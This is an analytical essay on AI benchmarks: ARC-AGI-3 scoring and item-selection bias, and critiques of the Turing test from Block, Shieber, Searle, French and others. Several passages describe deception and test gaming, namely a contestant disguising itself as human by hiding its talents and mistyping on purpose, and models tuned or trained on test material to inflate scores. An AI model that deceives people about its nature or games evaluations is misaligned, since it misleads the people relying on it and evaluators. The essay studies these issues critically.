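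ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public ones. All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only two out of 14 finished bp35. Across the 25 games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) were complete solutions, and in 15 games fewer than half of the players finished. The true figure for the general public is probably lower, because the designers left out sessions in which people barely tried and counted only attempts that lasted more than 30 actions. The private games, on which the foundation ranks machines, are also harder than the public ones.

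Machine scores are hard to compare with this 42% because they depend on how many actions the machine takes compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the machine takes a, the machine scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap. A machine that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so a player who completes only three of five levels can't score above 40%. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, which leaves out everyone who gave up. A machine that scores 100% has therefore matched the people who succeeded, and an average person would score far less.

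At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* then reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores later rose sharply, as the following results on the semi-private games show.

| Model | When reported | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
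| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | Not reported |

In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write between moves. In the other, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, with long histories condensed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much this matters for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed all six levels of a game called cd82 once it kept its earlier reasoning. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 also finished it. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the adapter seems the fairer comparison with them. In defense of the standard setup, ARC Prize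 argues that it treats every company's model alike.

ARC Prize's own analysis, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, found that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The designers had expected that even a machine able to finish the games would need much more trial and error than a person. The best run cost about $19,000, or about $340 a game, while the people cost roughly $13 per game they tried.

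In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, one of Kocijan's co-authors on the Winograd paper, called the result great and impressive but not proof of general intelligence. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence either, because the games have fixed rules and a definite end.

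### What choosing the items does to the scores

In all these tests, the designers set the human score, or tried to, before testing any machine, by discarding items that people couldn't do. Most also looked for items that the machines of the day couldn't do, a condition von Ahn included in his definition with the word "current". A large gap between people and machines at launch is therefore partly a result of how the designers chose the items, and is weaker evidence about the abilities of either than it seems.

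| Test | How designers chose items for people | People's measured score | Machines' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHAs | Pictures and text meant to be legible to most people | 50–85% | 85–100% |
| Winograd schemas | Experts wrote sentences with an obvious answer | About 92% | 90% in 2019 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two people solved part of each puzzle | 75% of attempts | 91% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | At least two people finished each game | 42% of attempts (public games) | Up to 100% for efficiency |

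A rule that two people in ten must succeed is a weak one. Suppose that only 20% of the population can finish a certain game. The chance that at least two of ten random players finish it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.62,

so the designers would keep the game more often than not, although 80% of people can't do it. Even a game that only one person in ten can finish has a 26% chance of getting in. "Solvable by humans" here means that some humans can solve each item, and it doesn't follow that anybody can solve all of them. Participants tried about nine games each, so nobody has attempted the full set.

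The rule also makes the recorded human scores a little too high. If 20% of people can finish a game, the designers keep it only when at least two of their ten players succeed, and in those cases an average of about 28% of the players will have finished it. The only way to remove this bias is to test the chosen items on a new group of people. This would be cheap, and the foundation's tests would be more convincing if it had done so.

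The same rule applies whether a machine scores 1% or 99%, so none of this explains away the machines' progress. The more serious problem is that machines can be trained for the test. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from the tests of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, but it used the right colour for each number in its reasoning, so it had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. A developer can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and learn from them, until little in the real test is new to it. Models beat the Winograd challenge, which tested what pronouns refer to, in the same way.

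The designers reply that each version measured something real while it lasted. Von Ahn and colleagues had similarly argued in 2003 that either a CAPTCHA holds and a website can keep bots out, or somebody breaks it and has solved a hard problem in computer vision. ARC-AGI-1 supports the reply best. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers made language models more than 10,000 times larger, but the best score rose only from 20% to 34%. It rose sharply when models began to reason before answering, a change that also later made them good at programming. If the test had measured only size or memory, scores would have risen much earlier. The case is weaker for ARC-AGI-2, given what Gemini had already been exposed to.

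Chollet wrote at the time of the o3 result that we will have general intelligence when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, any single pass matters less than how long designers need to find the next set of tasks. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years and ARC-AGI-2 less than two, and GPT-6 Astra mastered ARC-AGI-3 in under six months. The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, which will test inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones. Ordinary people don't find that easy, so the designers may have trouble finding two in ten who can do it.

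## Whether the test measures conversation or intelligence

Turing's game requires a machine to talk well and, unlike a grid puzzle, to seem human. Critics object to both requirements. Some argue that a machine could talk well without any intelligence, so passing would show very little. Others argue that an intelligent machine could fail merely because it differs from people. The same test can have both faults.

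### A stored reply for every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass the test although nobody would call it intelligent. He was disputing the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else. He left out the human judge, whom a program like ELIZA might fool, and assumed for the sake of argument that people could define a sensible reply.

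Block's machine relies on there being a limited number of different conversations that a person can type in an hour. A large, well-funded team goes through them all and stores those in which one speaker always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the team might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and sends back the second sentence. After the interrogator answers, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and sends the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

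The machine replies well to anything, but it only searches a list. Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a good pun, somebody on the team that wrote the list thought of the pun. He compared it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's play looks brilliant but is no evidence of skill. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. He would still call Martians with quite different mental machinery intelligent, as long as they weren't looking up their answers.

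Testing a robot, as Harnad later proposed, would not in principle rule out Block's machine. If the robot's eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots, like a newspaper photograph, only a finite number of picture sequences are possible in an hour, and a team with enough time could store a response to each one.

Block's machine would have to store a vast number of conversations. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and Block supposed, admittedly at random, that 10¹⁵ of them also make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block pointed out that the team could save space by storing only one reply to each remark. Only the interrogator's 50 sentences would then multiply the possibilities, but that still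 leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

Block replied that the size doesn't matter. If "intelligent" means "able to reply sensibly", a single conceivable counterexample refutes the definition, even if nobody could ever build it. He is right about definitions, but Turing wasn't offering one. According to McDermott's *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot made this objection in 2009. They argued that Turing needed to claim only that, in the actual world, where no such table exists, machines that do well in the game think.

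### No room for the table

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) used the size of the table to defend the test. He accepted that Block's machine is conceivable, but asked what a pass would show about a machine small enough to fit inside the universe. An interrogator sees only a few conversations, and has to infer from them both that the machine would do well in others and that it isn't using a table.

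An interrogator can estimate how a machine would do in other conversations by sampling some at random, much as one could estimate how much of a board is red by throwing darts at it. Suppose a machine counts as able to converse if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. The interrogator picks k conversations at random, and the machine replies sensibly in more than three-quarters of them. Shieber showed that a machine below the halfway mark has a probability of less than e^(−k/16) of doing this, which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. He took the idea from interactive proofs, a technique in computer science in which one party convinces another by answering randomly chosen questions, and the chance of error shrinks with every round.

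To rule out a table, Shieber compared its size with the length of the test. Each extra bit of information in a conversation doubles the number of possible conversations, so the table grows exponentially with the length of the test. He then made a generous estimate of how much the universe could store. He assumed one bit in every cube with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale below which any attempt to store information would create a black hole, and arrived at fewer than 10²⁰⁰ bits. A little under 670 bits of conversation are enough to produce 10²⁰⁰ possibilities, and English carries about one bit per character. A table that covered every conversation of 670 characters, or about 140 words, would not fit in the universe, and people can say 140 words in less than a minute. If the estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the test would need about 800 words.

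The same calculation gives a much shorter length for a real machine. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits. The base-2 logarithm of that is about 43, so a table of that size could cover conversations of about 43 characters, or nine words. A language model that chats for five minutes therefore isn't looking up whole conversations.

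This result is limited because Shieber's calculation assumes that the interrogator picks at random from all possible conversations, while real interrogators mostly make small talk. Block suggested a simpler machine, with a modest number of stored conversations and some of ELIZA's tricks. He thought it might do as well as most people, since people in a long test get bored, ramble and complain about the test. Such a machine would have a good chance against an interrogator who always asks about the weekend. Shieber also warned about the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics that the machine handles well. The transcript then looks like a pass, and an outsider reading it can't tell that the topics were restricted.

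Ruling out a lookup table doesn't prove intelligence either. Shieber acknowledged this and claimed only to have answered Block. Block had already argued that anyone who requires a machine to be compact has conceded his main point, because compactness is a fact about the machine's insides. Shieber replied that a conversation can reveal whether a machine is compact. Block showed that behaviour alone can't define intelligence, but it can still be excellent evidence about what produces it, as Shieber showed.

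Block imagined a second machine that is harder to exclude by size. It tracks every elementary particle in a philosopher's body and works out what the philosopher's fingers would type. It would need no more equipment to run for a decade than for an hour. Block thought this machine would be doing physics, not philosophy. Fewer people share that intuition, because the machine reproduces every step of the philosopher's thinking and not just its results. Block made a similar claim about a robot that simulates a person's psychology, but he later told Shieber that this claim went too far.

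McDermott, a computer scientist, attacked the intuition that Block's table is no more intelligent than a toaster. If scientists wrote a program that thinks as a person does, an engineer could run it in advance on every possible input and store its replies, much as programmers often speed up software by doing part of the work beforehand. The result would be Block's table, although no team had invented the answers. (The table would also have to store the timing of every letter, since Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.) McDermott argued that anyone who credits the original program with a mind should credit the faster version with one too. This is less convincing than Shieber's reply, because the stored program would have done its thinking before the interrogator arrived, and it is at least odd to say that the table is still thinking.

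### The Chinese room

In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, he answers Chinese messages by following rules, without understanding the messages. If the rules were just a list of questions with their answers, the room would be the same as Block's machine and couldn't exist. But Searle's argument is harder to dismiss on grounds of size, because he meant it to cover every program, including those small enough to run. He held that a program only moves symbols around according to their shapes, and that doing this, however well, is never enough to know what the symbols mean.

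Defenders of machine thought usually answer Searle that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules and paper does, just as a brain understands although no single part of it does. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, a New Atlantis essay from before the era of language models, rejects this comparison because whether the room thinks at all is the point in dispute. Everyone already knows that brains think, so the only question about a brain is which parts are responsible.

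The same essay compares Searle to a man who owns the only table of sines (a trigonometric function) and sells values from it. His customers take him for a great mathematician, but the mathematician is whoever wrote the table. The comparison works well against a list of stored answers, but much less well against a program that produces a suitable reply to a sentence nobody has written before, because nobody else wrote that reply.

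Shieber thought that Searle's argument rested on an article of faith and gave it little space, but he described the underlying disagreement well. Some philosophers treat intelligence like a cold. A boy who wants to miss school can fake a cough, so symptoms aren't enough. Others treat it like fluency in Italian, which nobody can fake for an hour, because speaking perfect Italian for an hour is what being fluent means. Two people could watch the same machine pass every test and still disagree about which comparison fits, so no experiment of Turing's kind can settle this.

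### Weak judges and purpose-built machines

The judges may also ask poor questions. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford pointed out in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) that psychology students learn early not to design an experiment that succeeds by finding no difference. If a judge can't tell a machine from a person, the machine may be as good as a person, or the judge may have asked the wrong questions. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what the right questions are, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

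They illustrated this with Turing's man–woman game. The linguist Robin Lakoff had found that American women use a wider range of colour words than men, who will often call both crimson and scarlet "red". A judge who knew this would look out for it, and a man who knew it would learn the words. Linguists will keep finding such differences, so nobody can say when a judge has looked hard enough. Judges' ideas of what only people can do also change. Pascal's calculating machine astonished scholars in the seventeenth century because arithmetic seemed to require a mind. ELIZA impressed people at first, but by the 1990s judges in the Loebner contest recognised programs as machines at the first hint that they resembled it.

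Later experiments have answered part of this criticism. Jones and Bergen's games against ELIZA showed that their interrogators could detect a weak machine. A win rate also measures partial success, which Hayes and Ford had complained the game couldn't do. Their point about the judges still holds, though. The commercial detector GPTZero could usually pick out the human from the same conversations, so the transcripts contained evidence that the interrogators missed.

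Hayes and Ford also disliked the skill that the game rewards. A witness has to think about how to seem human, rather than think like a person and talk accordingly. It also has to hide any talent that people lack and make its human opponent look mechanical. Hayes and Ford called the ideal contestant "an artificial con artist". One Loebner winner sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human speed.

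This makes it important to know what a machine's designers were trying to do. The online dispute of 2013 over harder tasks began with the argument that a pass means less if the machine was built to pass. If a program designed to track rats through a city also did well under questioning, the best explanation would be that it had some general ability. A program designed for the test may have only the skills that the test checks.

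Tuning programs for the test can make a pass much weaker evidence of intelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of candidates are intelligent and that an intelligent machine would pass 60% of the time. If untuned, unintelligent programs would pass 1% of the time, a pass raises the probability that a candidate is intelligent from 10% to 87%. If designers tune these programs until they pass 30% of the time, a pass raises the probability only to 18%.

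Language models fall somewhere between the rat-tracker and Eugene Goostman. Companies train them to predict text and then to be useful assistants, which usually includes admitting that they are machines, so their skill at conversation doesn't come from trying to win Turing's game. But Jones and Bergen chose their persona prompt by testing several, so they tuned the last and most visible layer of behaviour for the test.

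### What open questioning can reach

Turing expected people to say that a machine had merely learned its lines. In reply, his 1950 paper imagines an oral examination about a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the sonnet's first line, and the witness says it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick, a jolly character in Dickens, wouldn't mind the comparison. The witness explains that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

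Every reply here depends on the one before it, and the subject moves from metre to manners to Dickens within a few lines. A program that relied on stored facts about sonnets would soon fail to follow the conversation. Turing's better-known sample of questioning is much weaker, as the New Atlantis essay points out. When the witness says that it never could write poetry, the interrogator drops the subject and asks for a sum, although a few more questions about poetry might have shown whether it was human.

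The philosopher Daniel Dennett based a 1985 essay defending the test on this kind of follow-up. He held that nothing could win the game without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things, because a brief conversation can probe any of them. In one of his examples, the interrogator tells the witness a joke about an Irishman who gets three wishes from a genie. The man uses the first on a pint of Guinness that refills itself as he drinks, and the second on another of the same. The interrogator then asks the witness to explain what is funny or sad about the joke. A good answer requires some grasp of wishes, drink, waste and foolishness, and no one could prepare for every such story. Dennett thought Turing's test was strong enough as it stood and wrote, in a passage that Shieber quotes, "I defy anyone to improve upon it."

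Dennett was defending a test in which the interrogator uses the freedom to ask about anything. When Scott Aaronson questioned the chatbot Eugene Goostman this way in 2014, it couldn't say how many legs a camel has. Today's language models can explain a joke and defend a sonnet, which on Dennett's account is real evidence of ability. But the published win rates provide little such evidence, since interrogators in Jones and Bergen's study tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games.

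### A test for seagulls

Robert French accepted Turing's claim that anything able to pass would be intelligent, but objected that only something that had lived a human life could pass. His paper *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) begins with a parable about an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't agree on what flying is, so they settle on a test. They watch a seagull on one radar screen and an inventor's machine on another, and certify that the machine flies only if they can't tell which is which. The test correctly excludes stones and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds, and perhaps seagulls from other islands.

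French then described questions that would expose a machine as surely as the radar exposes a helicopter. Before the game, the interrogator asks a sample of ordinary people from the same culture these questions and averages their answers. The interrogator then asks both witnesses the same questions and picks as human the one whose answers are closer to the average.

One kind of cue depends on reaction time. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". The strengths of thousands of such links reflect a lifetime of experience, and a machine would need all of them to reproduce the human pattern of delays. A typed chat would hide this cue, because the differences are tiny compared with the time needed to type an answer.

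French's other questions don't require timing the answers. He invented the words "Flugblogs" and "Flugly" and asked how well they would work as names for particular things, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most English speakers would agree that Flugblogs is a terrible name for a breakfast cereal, because it suggests "ugh", "blob" and "bog". Flugly is a charming name for a teddy bear, because it sounds like "snugly" and "cuddly" and even its "ugly" is endearing, but it doesn't suit a glamorous film star. People can make these judgments at once but would struggle to explain them. He also proposed rating one familiar thing as another, such as dry leaves as hiding places, radios as musical instruments or purses as weapons. Rating dry leaves this way draws on knowing that children hide in piles of them, which dictionaries don't mention.

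Small differences on such questions add up. If the human witness comes closer to the average on 55% of questions, an interrogator who asks 100 questions and chooses whichever witness comes closer more often will pick the human about 84% of the time.

An organiser might ban these questions as unfair, since a poor feel for cereal names doesn't show a lack of intelligence. French replied that nobody could draw up the ban, because asking how funny a joke is, or how well a slogan suits a product, draws on the same hidden associations. So do some of Turing's own questions. In his sonnet examination, a machine could know everything about metre and still not know that a comparison to a winter's day would be unwelcome. For this reason French thought any attempt to make the test measure intelligence in general was "doomed to failure", and he recommended looking at abilities such as categorising, generalising,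 making analogies and learning. Chollet's grid puzzles come close to what he had in mind.

Even if people learn these associations by living, a machine might still learn them another way. Peter Turney's program of 2001 tried to recover them by counting how often words occur together in 350 million web pages. According to *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, it failed on even simple questions because such counts ignore context and the relations between things. A language model learns far more from text than which words occur together, so this defence of French is much less convincing now.

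French may still be right that a well-prepared interrogator could tell machines from people. In Zhang and colleagues' word-association task, people could barely distinguish machines' answers from human ones, but a classifier trained on examples did better. French's interrogator, who has survey averages to compare answers against, is more like the classifier than like an ordinary judge. But this interrogator would show only that a machine's associations differ from those of one group of people at one time, and a brilliant person from another culture would also give odd ratings to an invented name like "Flugly".

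Hayes and Ford drew a similar comparison with flight. Early inventors gave their gliders beaks and flapping wings because birds were the only example they had. The Wright brothers succeeded by treating lift, power and control as separate problems, and aeroplanes now fly faster than any bird but can't land on a branch. Hayes and Ford thought that disguising a computer's superhuman talents so that it could pass would be like gluing feathers to an aeroplane. They also suspected that computers might never manage human conversation. Language models have proved that guess wrong, but the objection to disguising a computer's talents doesn't depend on it. French (2012), in *Moving beyond the Turing Test*, took a similar view about aims and argued that computers should interact with people instead of imitating them.

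### The average person

Kabbach's more specific version of the objection is that a machine has to resemble the average person, who is no genius and makes mistakes. He traces this way of thinking to Adolphe Quetelet, a nineteenth-century Belgian astronomer. Astronomers averaged many measurements of a star to cancel out errors, and Quetelet did the same with people, treating each individual as a flawed copy of an "Average Man". Turing's average interrogator is the same sort of average, calculated from the verdicts of many judges.

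Spelling shows the difference between average and ideal behaviour. Everyone agrees on how to spell English correctly, but hardly anyone always does, so a program that never misspells a word meets a standard that people set for themselves and fail to reach. Kabbach calls building such systems "artificial smartness" and reserves "artificial intelligence" for Turing's project of modelling how people ordinarily behave. He concluded that models like ChatGPT were unlikely to pass the test, because their makers want correct answers and nobody pays for a machine that makes mistakes. Adding random errors wouldn't help, because the machine would need to make the errors that people typically make.

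Jones and Bergen's results support part of this. Models mostly lost until they were prompted to adopt a casual, not very knowledgeable persona, which fits Kabbach's concession that developers could make a model pass if they wanted to. GPT-4.5's score doesn't fit his account. A perfect copy of the average person would win half its games, but GPT-4.5 won almost three-quarters. Kabbach offers a possible explanation when he says that human witnesses in a competition behave as they think a normal person should. Judges may then be rewarding their idea of a normal person, which real people don't quite match.

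### Intelligence and humanlikeness

More capable machines and more knowledgeable witnesses don't reliably do better in the test, though they should if it measured intelligence. Without a persona prompt, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it can write working software. With the same persona prompt, GPT-5 won barely more of its longer games than the much older LLaMa-3.1. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something.

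Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, along with a formal version for the proof-checking program Lean. The conjecture had been a famous open problem about the limits of efficient computation. A machine that could prove it would have to hide that ability to pass as human in Turing's game.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test is best understood as a test of humanlikeness. They suggest that in 1950 a machine's lack of intelligence would have been the main thing to give it away, so Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess and arithmetic. Computers are now so good at both that skill in them no longer distinguishes people from machines, and interrogators look for personality and an ordinary way of talking. Intelligence still matters, but it is no longer enough to pass.

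The argument that surface tricks alone can't beat a real person fails if interrogators prefer the tricks, as the Finnish judges did. A comparison between models supports it better. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had the same instructions about slang and short answers, but GPT-4.5 won far more of its games, so something other than the instructions made the difference. It might be a better sense of what the other person expects, a social ability that people normally count as part of intelligence, or it might only be a more natural style.

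According to Jones and Bergen, an interrogator's verdict depends on how well a witness fits their idea of a human and how badly it fits their idea of an AI. If people come to associate missing apostrophes and feigned ignorance with chatbots, the persona that won in 2025 will start to lose, even if the model behind it stays the same.
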